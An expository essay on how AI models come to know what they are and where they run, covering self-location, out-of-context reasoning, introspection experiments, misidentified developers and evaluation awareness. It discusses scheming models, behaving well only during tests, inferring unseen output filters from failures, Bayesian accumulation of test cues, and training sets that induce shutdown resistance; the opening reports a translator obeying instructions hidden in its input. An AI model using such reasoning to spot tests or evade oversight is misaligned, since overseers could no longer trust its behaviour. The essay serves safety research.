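In February 2026 users discovered that the translator sometimes followed instructions included in the text to be translated. One user who tested this systematically on 7 February got correct answers to simple arithmetic and a question about the capital of France, and a plain account of the Tiananmen Square protests. Asked what it was, the system replied that it was a large language model trained by Google. It said it was unsure which model, at least when the question offered uncertainty as an acceptable answer. It also answered yes when asked whether it was conscious, but only about half of the attempts at that question got an answer.

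Several other people could not reproduce any of this. Others saw it on a desktop computer but not on a phone. One person's version translated "large language model" into French and back as "tall language model", which suggested an older system. Google may have been serving different models to different users. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reported that the problem affected only the Advanced mode, mostly with languages such as Chinese and Japanese, and that Google had not commented publicly.

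Some of the replies also looked like generic text. The system said it believed in Jesus, Buddha and Allah, denied that it spoke French, and left a blank for the colour when describing its hair. Commenters concluded that it was producing examples of how someone might answer rather than describing itself. That is a good reason to disregard its claim to be conscious. Its claim to be a language model is true, but it may be a stock phrase, and nobody showed that it affected any translation.

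The answers about arithmetic and Tiananmen Square are better evidence, because they show abilities and knowledge that the service had no need to display. Whatever Google did to narrow the model left these in place and accessible to ordinary users. Translation models don't all behave this way. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found that general models sometimes answered questions they were supposed to translate. The researchers prepared their test questions with a model fine-tuned specifically for translation because it had no such tendency.

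A translation model that never replies to the text it translates could still know as much as the general model it was built from. It might have lost its tendency to follow instructions but kept the facts, just as Luo and colleagues' model stopped writing French but could still read it. Lee and colleagues' two student models gave nearly identical outputs, and only further training revealed which of them had once known Korean. A similar test for whether a translation model knows about its substrate would be to train it on facts about AI systems and see whether it learns them faster than a model that has never encountered them.

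## How a model comes to apply facts about AI to itself

A foundation model that has been narrowed to a particular service usually still knows many general facts about chips, training and oversight. For most plans about its own training or overseers, the model also needs to apply such facts to itself, going from "developers train language models this way" to "developers trained me this way". This step is called self-location.

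### A formal definition

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and has self-locating knowledge, meaning it knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with Brad Pitt, who has amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't act on the news until he realises that it is about him.

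An appendix restates the conditions as behaviour that a researcher could test. Let *M*(*x*) be the output of model *M* for input *x* when it always picks the likeliest next word. The model knows a statement *φ* if

*M*(*x*) = "Yes" for every *x* that means "Is *φ* true?"

To meet the condition about development, *M* must know each of a set of facts about how models like it are made. To meet the one about stages, it must know that an input comes from its training data exactly when it does. The condition for self-location uses a reward *R*(*y*|*x*), the score that *M* would get for output *y* on input *x*. For every *x*,

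if *M* knows that *ŷ* is the output with the highest *R*(*y*|*x*), then *M*(*x*) = *ŷ*.

In other words, a model that can identify the best-scoring answer must also give it.

Suppose the people who rate a translation service prefer flowery wording. Its model answers "Yes" when asked whether flowery translations score best, but still translates plainly. The model fails the condition, perhaps because it doesn't connect the raters with its own work. But it might make that connection and still translate plainly, because nothing in its training made it pursue ratings. The condition doesn't distinguish these cases, since it combines self-location with use. A model can also pass out of habit if training has already pushed it into flowery wording. Berglund and colleagues don't claim that their formalisation is particularly good, and they note that no model draws every conclusion that follows from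 its knowledge. A failure to meet the condition therefore gives a developer little assurance that a service is ignorant.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. It distinguishes general information, such as how machine learning works, from self-locating information, which is a model's knowledge that it is a particular kind of model, being trained at a particular laboratory, on a particular reward signal, during a particular period. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that advanced models will absorb huge amounts of general information, and is somewhat less sure about the self-locating kind.

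In a footnote, Carlsmith tells any language model training on his report that it is at OpenAI, on a particular server. He then admits that he made up the details and that the model might be Google's. Every company's copy of the report would contain the same sentence, so a model can't learn from it which company is training it.

### Whether pretraining is enough

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what other people wrote, not for describing itself accurately. Berglund and colleagues speculate that self-location could still arise if it improved the predictions. Suppose the training data include a paper explaining that the developers dropped any document from those data that shared a run of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with another. When a passage has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, a model that applies the paper to its own data can rule out the token that would continue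 the match. The paper might also help by listing whose documents the developers left out, or the date on which they stopped collecting from each site.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn the same patterns from many examples before it ever made use of the paper. Their own illustration shows a further weakness. They imagine a human researcher who reads the paper before trying to predict the same data. The paper would help her once she recognised which dataset she was looking at, but she wouldn't conclude that she was a language model. Concluding "I am the model that this dataset trains" would not improve her predictions, and it isn't clear that it would improve a model's.

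Self-location might also arise as a by-product if it made the model's picture of the world simpler. A model's training data come mostly from American websites of the 2020s, a small and odd sample of everything people have written. That sample makes sense if the thing processing it is a language model. Self-location could also have a more practical use in predicting text that other AI models wrote. A model could predict such text more easily by drawing on its own tendencies than by working out the author's from scratch, so training would reward it for recognizing that the author resembles it. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but they would also have to consider what people have written about AI.

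Byrnes argued the opposite in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. Just as Hume held that no "ought" follows from an "is", Byrnes held that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective. He imagined that his system, running on a supercomputer in Mexico, had found a cure for cancer. It would learn about the famous oracle in Mexico from the news and might even read the oracle's source code. It would model the oracle as it models everything else, though only roughly, because a perfect simulation of itself would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. If someone then asked how Alzheimer's disease was most likely to be cured, it might answer that scientists in Mexico will get the treatment from their oracle, describing its own future without identifying the oracle as itself.

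Byrnes noticed a weakness in this arrangement. If the system predicted that the oracle in Mexico would manipulate people, its own answers could include the manipulation. He thought such a mistake extremely unlikely, but suggested asking for a cure found by people without access to any AI oracle.

Byrnes had claimed that an ideal predictor of the whole internet would never contain the statement that it was a computer running a prediction method. He later conceded that such a predictor works by selecting a program, and that the program might well represent itself. A commenter thought that a successor to GPT-2, another of his examples, could also represent itself. Byrnes replaced the post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note there that he was no longer excited about this direction.

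The limited evidence suggests that pretraining produces some self-location, but not much. Owain Evans, who worked on *Taken out of context* and on a later dataset for measuring situational awareness, says in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that models generally score much worse before post-training than after it. But on a task that involved writing at length about itself and its situation, GPT-4 had some success before post-training, which surprised Evans and his colleagues more than the better answers of a finished chatbot did. Low scores before post-training are hard to interpret, because a model at that stage may continue a list of questions with more questions instead of answering them.

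### How post-training supplies the link

Before post-training, "I" in a model's output can refer to anyone, such as a nurse on a forum or a character in a novel. To make a chatbot, developers train the model on conversations in which one speaker is a named AI assistant, and reward the replies that suit that assistant. If a user asks what the assistant had for breakfast, a reply that AI models don't eat scores higher than "eggs". After many such examples, the model writes as the assistant by default, and it fills in what "I" can and cannot do from what it learned about AI models in pretraining.

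Berglund and colleagues point out that this stage, unlike pretraining, rewards accurate statements about the model. They doubt that it teaches much new knowledge, because it makes up a very small share of training and may penalize outputs that drift far from the model's earlier ones. But a model that already knows the facts about AI needs little new knowledge to apply them to itself. Berglund and colleagues also suggest that self-location acquired at this stage may be easier for people to control than if it emerged in pretraining, and therefore less dangerous.

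Evans thinks companies are already implicitly trying to make their models situationally aware at this stage. In the long writing task, the finished chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, correctly guessed that it might be taking part in a study of self-awareness in language models, although the question had not mentioned a study.

Carlsmith notes that when a model says "I'm GPT-4", it may only be giving a memorised reply to a certain kind of question, but he is wary of relying on that explanation for capable models. If the claim fits with the rest of a model's behaviour as smoothly as real understanding would, he would assume by default that the model has something like understanding. If a model named itself correctly but agreed to post a parcel by hand, there would be some reason to doubt that it understood what it was saying about itself.

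If developers train a translation service directly from a pretrained model, using only pairs of sentences, nothing in this training rewards it for applying facts about AI to itself. When it outputs "I am hungry", "I" refers to whoever wrote the original text. The service will therefore probably have only the self-location that pretraining gave it. If developers start from a finished chatbot instead, the model already applies facts about AI to itself, and the service may keep doing so, just as it keeps other knowledge. Google's translator, which called itself a large language model, may be an example.

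Reinforcement learning could supply part of the link without any persona. Byrnes thought his proposal was incompatible with reinforcement learning because a traditional reinforcement learning system has a special concept of its own actions. Trial and error doesn't always require one, since Thompson's circuits had no concepts at all. But a parcel scheduler that plans ahead and learns from the results has to represent which routes are its own proposals and what follows from them. It could learn this from parcel data alone, without any text about AI.

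A service's work can also push it towards self-location. Carlsmith's example is a personal assistant that answers email and arranges meetings. It works better if it knows the time, whose assistant it is and what it can do, and with live internet access it can read about the company that built it. He thinks it is less clear that coding needs situational awareness. He considers such awareness worth trying to avoid, but expects it by default in certain kinds of advanced system unless developers actively work against it.

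### Measuring self-location

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from lowest to highest: a system can identify itself as an AI model, tell testing from ordinary use, understand its own training, reason about how its outputs will affect its future, and predict its own behaviour. The paper places leading models firmly at the lowest level and only partly at the next, but a system can pass the lowest level with a stock phrase.

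The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Evans and his colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt at a more demanding test. By Evans's account, it had about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and the researchers ran it on 19 models. Some questions asked for facts, such as the model's release date or architecture. Others asked what a language model can directly influence, or had the model distinguish its own writing from a person's.

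In a task called identity leverage, the prompt gave AI systems one instruction, such as answering in German, and gave humans a different one. A model that can recite "I am an AI" but doesn't apply it will follow the wrong instruction or try to follow both. Evans said this was surprisingly difficult for many models. In a still harder task, the model had to choose two words and give them particular probabilities of coming next, such as 70% and 30%. To succeed, it had to take the general fact that language models assign probabilities to words and use it to control its own output.

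*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts parts of that dataset for a broader test of 18 models. Its 14,381 items cover 15 abilities, and many of these, such as understanding social customs, have little to do with self-location. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. An appendix gives lower totals and puts DeepSeek-R1 narrowly ahead, so small differences between models mean little. The newest models tested date from August 2025, and current ones may do better.

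The part called Minimal Self comes closest to self-location. Its 1,456 two-choice questions ask, for example, whether "you" need three meals a day to live, or can change how you respond in future on the basis of this conversation. Models averaged about 81%, where guessing would give 50%. But a system prompt tells the model that "you" means itself, the AI. The prompt thus supplies the link the test is supposed to detect, and the model may need only general facts about software to answer. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the high scores come from safety training and from system prompts that make models acknowledge that they lack human experiences.

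In the Self-Recognition part, a model first continues a short piece of text. The researchers pair its continuation with the original human one and label the two writers Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one task, the model has to identify which entity it is. It can do this by picking the passage that reads like AI writing, which requires it to apply "AI model" to itself but not to know its own style in particular. In the other task, it has to assign each of two new passages to the right entity. Any careful reader could do that by comparing styles, so success on this task isn't evidence of self-location.

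The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6%. But the human test left out Minimal Self, and the researchers gave people a perfect score for Self-Recognition after three pilot participants had found it easy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether models know what they are.

Similar doubts apply to the wider literature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted. Scores on the 2024 dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. The review also criticises studies for not distinguishing between memorisation, consistent behaviour, well-judged confidence and true self-modelling. Some of this criticism doesn't apply to identity leverage, because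 the model has to act on the fact and can't pass by repeating it, but a capable model will also follow complicated instructions better.

Specialised services are harder to test than chatbots. Li and colleagues tried two models fine-tuned for special purposes. One, built for role-play, answered a puzzle about stacking blocks with menacing remarks from a fictional character. The other, Centaur, which predicts how people behave in psychology experiments, answered a multiple-choice question about a fishing trip by reciting the alphabet. Neither followed instructions reliably enough to get a meaningful score. A translation service that translated every question instead of answering it would have the same problem, and its failure would not be evidence that it lacks self-location.

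### Models that name the wrong developer

Models often misidentify themselves. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Baidu's ERNIE attributed itself to "OpenCore AI".

Krishna and Jain (*STEMMA*, 2026) tested 16 models with questions about their name, their developer and its country. They expected models to handle direct questions adequately, so they hid the questions inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and followed up to three times if a model avoided answering. MiniMax-M2.5 gave a false identity in the first person in 82% of conversations, while some other models almost never did. The rate could change quickly between versions, falling from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6.

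In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models trained to reason step by step before answering were better at identifying themselves. Four of them named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though they never gave the exact model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason in this way, did not seem to clearly recognize which model they were.

A system that learned its identity from text could easily give a competitor's name as its own, especially if the text included many replies from that competitor's chatbot, whereas it is hard to see why a system that read its identity off its own weights or chips would do so. *Just Ask* draws a similar conclusion about training text from the popularity of the best-known laboratories, whose output probably dominates fine-tuning data. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, in which a student model can copy the teacher's way of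 describing itself along with its skills. They suggest that the newer Qwen and Kimi models improved because their developers had trained them more firmly on their identity, but did not test this.

A model's outputs contain information about which model produced them. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit". The method needs only a record of how often each model gives each answer, and with forty answers it picked the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. An outsider with that record can identify some models more reliably than they identify themselves. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found similar clues in what AI agents write while attacking a decoy computer system, even when the agents had instructions to give a false name.

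Having the wrong name for itself does little to stop a model from applying facts about AI to itself. A model that mistakenly calls itself ChatGPT still counts itself among the AI models that companies train, test and monitor, and much of what it learned about ChatGPT's training will be roughly true of its own. Carlsmith doubts that a model needs many specifics before it can start to scheme. It could work out that scoring well now will probably serve its goals later, even if it doesn't know which model it is or what the date is.

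A model's mistakes about what it is matter more when its plans depend on particular details. If a parcel company's AI service mistakes itself for ChatGPT, it may plan around OpenAI's filters and overlook one the company installed last week. The service can't correct that mistake by reading the web, but it might discover the filter from how its own answers come back.

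## Inferring unstated facts from training data and internal states

A service might also infer facts about its substrate that nobody wrote down. It could combine clues from many training documents, none of which states the conclusion, and use that conclusion later with none of the clues in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, and it means that deleting the sentences that state a fact might not keep a service from learning it. A service could also learn about its substrate through introspection, by drawing on its own internal states, even if no text about the service existed.

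### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, to predict how far and in what direction each of five unnamed cities lies from familiar ones. Each unnamed city had only a label, such as "City 50337", and 5,045 training examples. One example put City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney. No example gave an unnamed city's real name or country, and the researchers used only familiar cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't find the answer from a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised.

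When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to name a labelled city, such as City 50337 (Paris), with no distances in the prompt, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When the models had to choose between a typical food of the city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of their probability on the right one. They did this without writing out any reasoning.

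The distances do settle the answer. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the Earth towards each place, and call it *k*ᵢ for a familiar city and *x* for the unnamed one. If the Earth is a sphere of radius *R* and the distance between the two is *d*ᵢ, then

*k*ᵢ · *x* = cos(*d*ᵢ/*R*),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The distance from Sydney alone leaves a circle of possible places, all about 3,100 km from the point opposite Sydney in the North Atlantic. Adding a second distance usually leaves two points, where the circles cross. Three distances give three equations for the three coordinates of *x*, and these have a single solution unless the three familiar cities lie on one great circle. With thousands of noisy distances, the errors largely average out.

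The model probably did nothing so explicit. It had already learned a lot about Paris in pretraining, including roughly how far it is from other places. If training connects the new label to that information, the errors on all the distances fall at once.

A developer who searched the training data for statements that City 50337 is Paris would find none to delete. Deleting the Sydney examples wouldn't help, because the other distances still fix the location. The developer would have to realise that the distances reveal the city, and then remove nearly all of them. In the same way, someone who deletes every statement about who made a service's chips may leave power bills, job adverts and speed tests that together point to one maker. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the remaining text still contains enough information to infer the answer.

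Out-of-context reasoning was unreliable in these experiments. In another task, the models saw single flips of coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling two such coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues could use the probabilities the models gave to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen, but the models' absolute accuracy was low. The models did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying two unnamed functions behind a set of numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where both were tested. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety, especially from ordinary training data, which is much messier than a list of distances. That judgement may not hold for current models.

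The ability can also come and go during pretraining. For *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved throughout pretraining and fine-tuned them on similar tasks with unnamed cities and functions. Performance rose and fell sharply from copy to copy, although scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. In a related test, the prompt gave about a hundred unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler without his name. From two trillion tokens of training onwards, the largest model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% in neighbouring copies. Wen and colleagues suspect that general solutions compete with shallow ones for limited capacity in the network. So if one version of a service fails to combine its clues, that is only weak evidence that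 the next version will fail too.

### Habits that no example describes

A model can also learn to describe its own behaviour from examples that only display it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation so that the other speaker would say a certain word. The models could describe these habits afterwards, although the training data never did.

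*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated all three experiments on other models. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" With adapters throughout the network, the answers matched the trained habit 100% of the time for gambling, 82% for insecure code, and 68% to 72% for the word game. With one adapter of the smallest possible size in a single layer, the match rates were about the same for gambling and code (100% and 85%) and somewhat lower for the word game.

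A single steering vector also reproduced nearly the whole effect. This suggests that a vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead a model both to choose risky gambles and to answer "risk" when asked about itself, without any check on its behaviour. The vectors for gambling and insecure code had almost nothing in common. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied either one to the other task, only 10% to 22% of answers described the habit correctly. A general ability to observe one's own behaviour should have carried over better between tasks.

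Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions change when their behaviour does. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general, and then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first stage, then fell to 0.19 after retraining. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rating and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order.

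The smaller models' self-ratings matched their answers less well. After retraining, the ratings improved, but many of the answers remained harmful. Even a good match is easy to explain, because a model that tends to say hostile things may also say them about itself.

Training can also give a model a false description of itself. In *Weird generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century, even on other subjects. The names contained no dates, but they were good evidence of when their user would have lived. Fine-tuning data can therefore indicate what sort of author would write it, and that author may be quite different from the model being trained. A service fine-tuned on old shipping records might become worse at describing itself, though it would probably keep its general knowledge of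 AI.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such cases, looking for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and replies that would produce an unrelated behaviour after fine-tuning. They found 6,575 such sets across eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Many also worked on model families other than that of the small model used in the search. A set counted if it made the behaviour measurably more common, so some of the effects may be slight.

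Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A developer may therefore read every training example for a delivery service, find nothing about shutdown or oversight, and still change how the service responds to both by training on them.

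### Models that predict themselves

All of these effects could come from training data alone. To test for introspection, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models on the same data to make the same predictions about the first. Even with the same data, the other models predicted the first less accurately than it predicted itself. The first model also adjusted its predictions when the researchers changed its behaviour. They concluded that it had access to information about itself that the others lacked.

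This doesn't extend to broad questions such as how often a model would lie. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests of things like lying under pressure and dropping a correct answer when a user objects. Most of these behaviours vary with the situation, so the researchers checked whether a model could tell where its own rates would be high or low. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04 when models were given a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

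But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. The largest models weren't clearly better than the smaller ones. Asking a model about itself mostly made its answers more flattering. Models behaved very differently from one another on several of the tests, so the poor results weren't simply due to a lack of distinctive behaviour to predict.

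Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why *Looking Inward* was more successful. A model works out its answer to one prompt in a single pass through the network, where training can connect that answer to a report about it, but how often the model does something across hundreds of situations isn't present in any one pass. When they fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, self-prediction improved within narrow limits, but the fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their reports partly described their earlier behaviour. On broad questions, a model's account of itself seems to come mainly from applying general facts about AI assistants, with a favourable slant, so it shows more self-location than introspection.

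Developers can train models to give better reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes one way to do it. The researchers make many copies of a model and train a known behaviour into each, such as answering maths questions correctly only after a password. They then train a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour, and try it on copies that it has not met. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of each copy as

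*θ*ᵢ = *θ*₀ + *τ*ᵢ,

where *θ*₀ stands for the original weights and *τ*ᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made. The adapter has to put *τ*ᵢ into words. In principle, a developer could use such an adapter to inspect a service before release and then remove it.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can test a model's access to its activations by changing them and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025). He made a steering vector for bread by comparing the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" with the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted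 as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and then named the right concept.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if that state changes. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output a word that happens to be active. He doesn't demonstrate this last condition directly. A stock phrase such as "I am a language model" is accurate but fails the second condition.

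Other researchers have since run similar tests on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) added the vector only while the model processed an earlier exchange, and removed it before questioning the model. Macar and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible.

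| Study | Model | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, including the right concept | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | the same, after reading about how introspection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
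| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | the same, with its refusal mechanism disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different prompts and injection strengths, and most rows don't require the model to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. The models named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

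They also found reasons for caution. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, it claimed 29% of the time to feel it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They think some real detection remains, because Qwen reported its own injections more often than any of these.

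Post-training seems to both create and hide this ability. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first distinguished the two cases after training on pairs of better and worse replies. But post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may be why disabling refusal helped so much. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a strong signal in Qwen's later layers that faded just before the output. The explanatory document helped the signal reach Qwen's output, but it reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A prompt that wrongly described a change to the weights worked about as well as the correct description, so the model apparently could not identify what kind of change had been made.

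Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight smaller models did not detect when their runs had been altered. The probability that an altered run scored higher than an unaltered one, counting ties as half, was 0.5007, or about chance. Yet a simple classifier that read the activations detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. After fine-tuning for the task, one model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The activations contained information that the models did not normally report, so asking a service about its internal states can underestimate what it could report after a little training.

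Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to oversight. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude typically called it an accident. If he also added the concept to the activations from just before that word, Claude was more likely to accept it as intended. A service with this ability might sometimes notice that someone had edited its replies, but it wouldn't know who.

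### From habits to chips

A model can introspect only on facts that make a difference inside it, as its habits and activations do, at least to some extent. Habits may also reveal part of the training process. For example, a translation service that can report its preference for flowery wording could combine this with general facts about training and guess that its raters liked such wording. None of these experiments tested that inference.

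The hardware leaves a much fainter trace. Chips round differently, so a sum that should equal 1 can come out as 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*). Over a whole reply, such differences can change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses. The researchers sent the same prompts to models on 30 combinations of chips and software, then trained a classifier on the replies. When the models always chose the most likely word, the classifier always identified which of three chip types had been used. When the models chose words with some randomness, its accuracy was 58% to 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, had already distinguished chips with 84% to 100% accuracy when they had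 access to the model itself.

The classifier could compare replies from the same model on different chips, but a service has only its own rounding errors to go on. These errors are also far smaller than the planted concepts that models often miss, so a service is very unlikely to identify its chip this way without outside help.

A model's internal states contain even less evidence of its server's location. The same chips and software produce the same numbers in Oregon as in Finland, so the model could not tell the two apart by introspection. Introspection also could not reveal a filter that reads an answer after the model has finished writing it. A service can learn about such things only from its inputs.

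### How much a few observations can settle

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent system could learn far more from a few inputs than people expect. In his story, a much cleverer humanity receives a slow series of images from beings outside its universe. It has years to study each one, works out the physics of the senders' world, and eventually outwits them. Yudkowsky claimed that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might not yet favour that theory. Each bit of evidence can halve the possibilities, and a single picture contains many bits.

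Critics, including the blogger titotal in 2023, reply that a few frames would fit many theories, including simpler ones than general relativity. For example, any three heights of the apple at equal time intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly, so three frames can't test whether the acceleration is constant. Other details in the pictures would help, but even a more intelligent observer couldn't use a picture to choose between two theories that both predict it.

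The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a system can consider a theory without enough evidence to accept it. This distinction matters most for safety when a plan depends on details, such as which filter a service faces.

A service built on a foundation model also starts with far more information than a webcam provides. It has already read about relativity and AI companies, so it doesn't have to come up with either idea itself. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues' models could identify Paris from distances because they already had something like a map. With this background, a service can quickly rule out many possibilities from a few observations, but it can't distinguish possibilities that predict the same observations. Models also fail to use much of the evidence they have. For example, vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, can't reliably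 work out that date.

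## Inferring the set-up from cues and anomalies during work

A filter that a parcel company installed last week isn't in any training data, and a model can't find it by introspection, but a service may still discover it while working. If several customers complain that they never got a reply, and all the missing replies contained phone numbers, the service can infer that something is removing messages that contain them. Requests, results and failures all provide some evidence about where a service runs and who checks its work.

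Most research on such inferences concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that an input comes from a test rather than ordinary use. A service with this ability could behave well only during tests, which would make the results a poor guide to how it treats customers. Self-location benchmarks measure what a model knows about itself in general, whereas for evaluation awareness the right answer can change from one input to the next.

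### How weak cues add up

Suppose that one in ten of the tasks a delivery scheduler receives is a test, so the odds that any given task is a test are 1 to 9. The scheduler then notices five odd things about a task. One street doesn't exist, the customer is called Jane Doe, every parcel weighs exactly one kilogram, nobody on the list has ordered before, and the request ends with strict rules for formatting the answer. By Bayes' rule, each cue changes the odds as follows:

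odds after the cue = odds before it × *P*(cue | test) / *P*(cue | ordinary use).

If each cue is three times as common in tests as in ordinary use, each one triples the odds. Five of them give

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27,

or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly weak evidence can accumulate. Any one of these cues alone would have left the probability at 25%.

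The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent, so that among tests, or among ordinary tasks, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely. They may well not be independent here, and if they aren't, a scheduler that assumed they were would be far too confident. Perhaps a single template produces all five cues, and the company also uses that template to train new staff. Then the first cue triples the odds, the other four add nothing, and the probability stays at 25%. In a milder case, each of the last four cues might be only 1.5 times as common in tests as in ordinary tasks, once the scheduler has seen the ones before it. The odds then rise by a factor of 3 × 1.5⁴, or about 15, which makes the probability 63%.

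The starting odds matter too. If only one task in 10,000 is a test, five independent cues raise the probability of a test to just 2.4%. A service that mostly handles real customers should therefore rarely conclude that it is being tested, however odd a request looks. But it may start from the wrong odds, because a model that spent its reinforcement learning on tasks with a score at the end could easily keep expecting one after training.

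### Telling tests from ordinary use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. On transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95.

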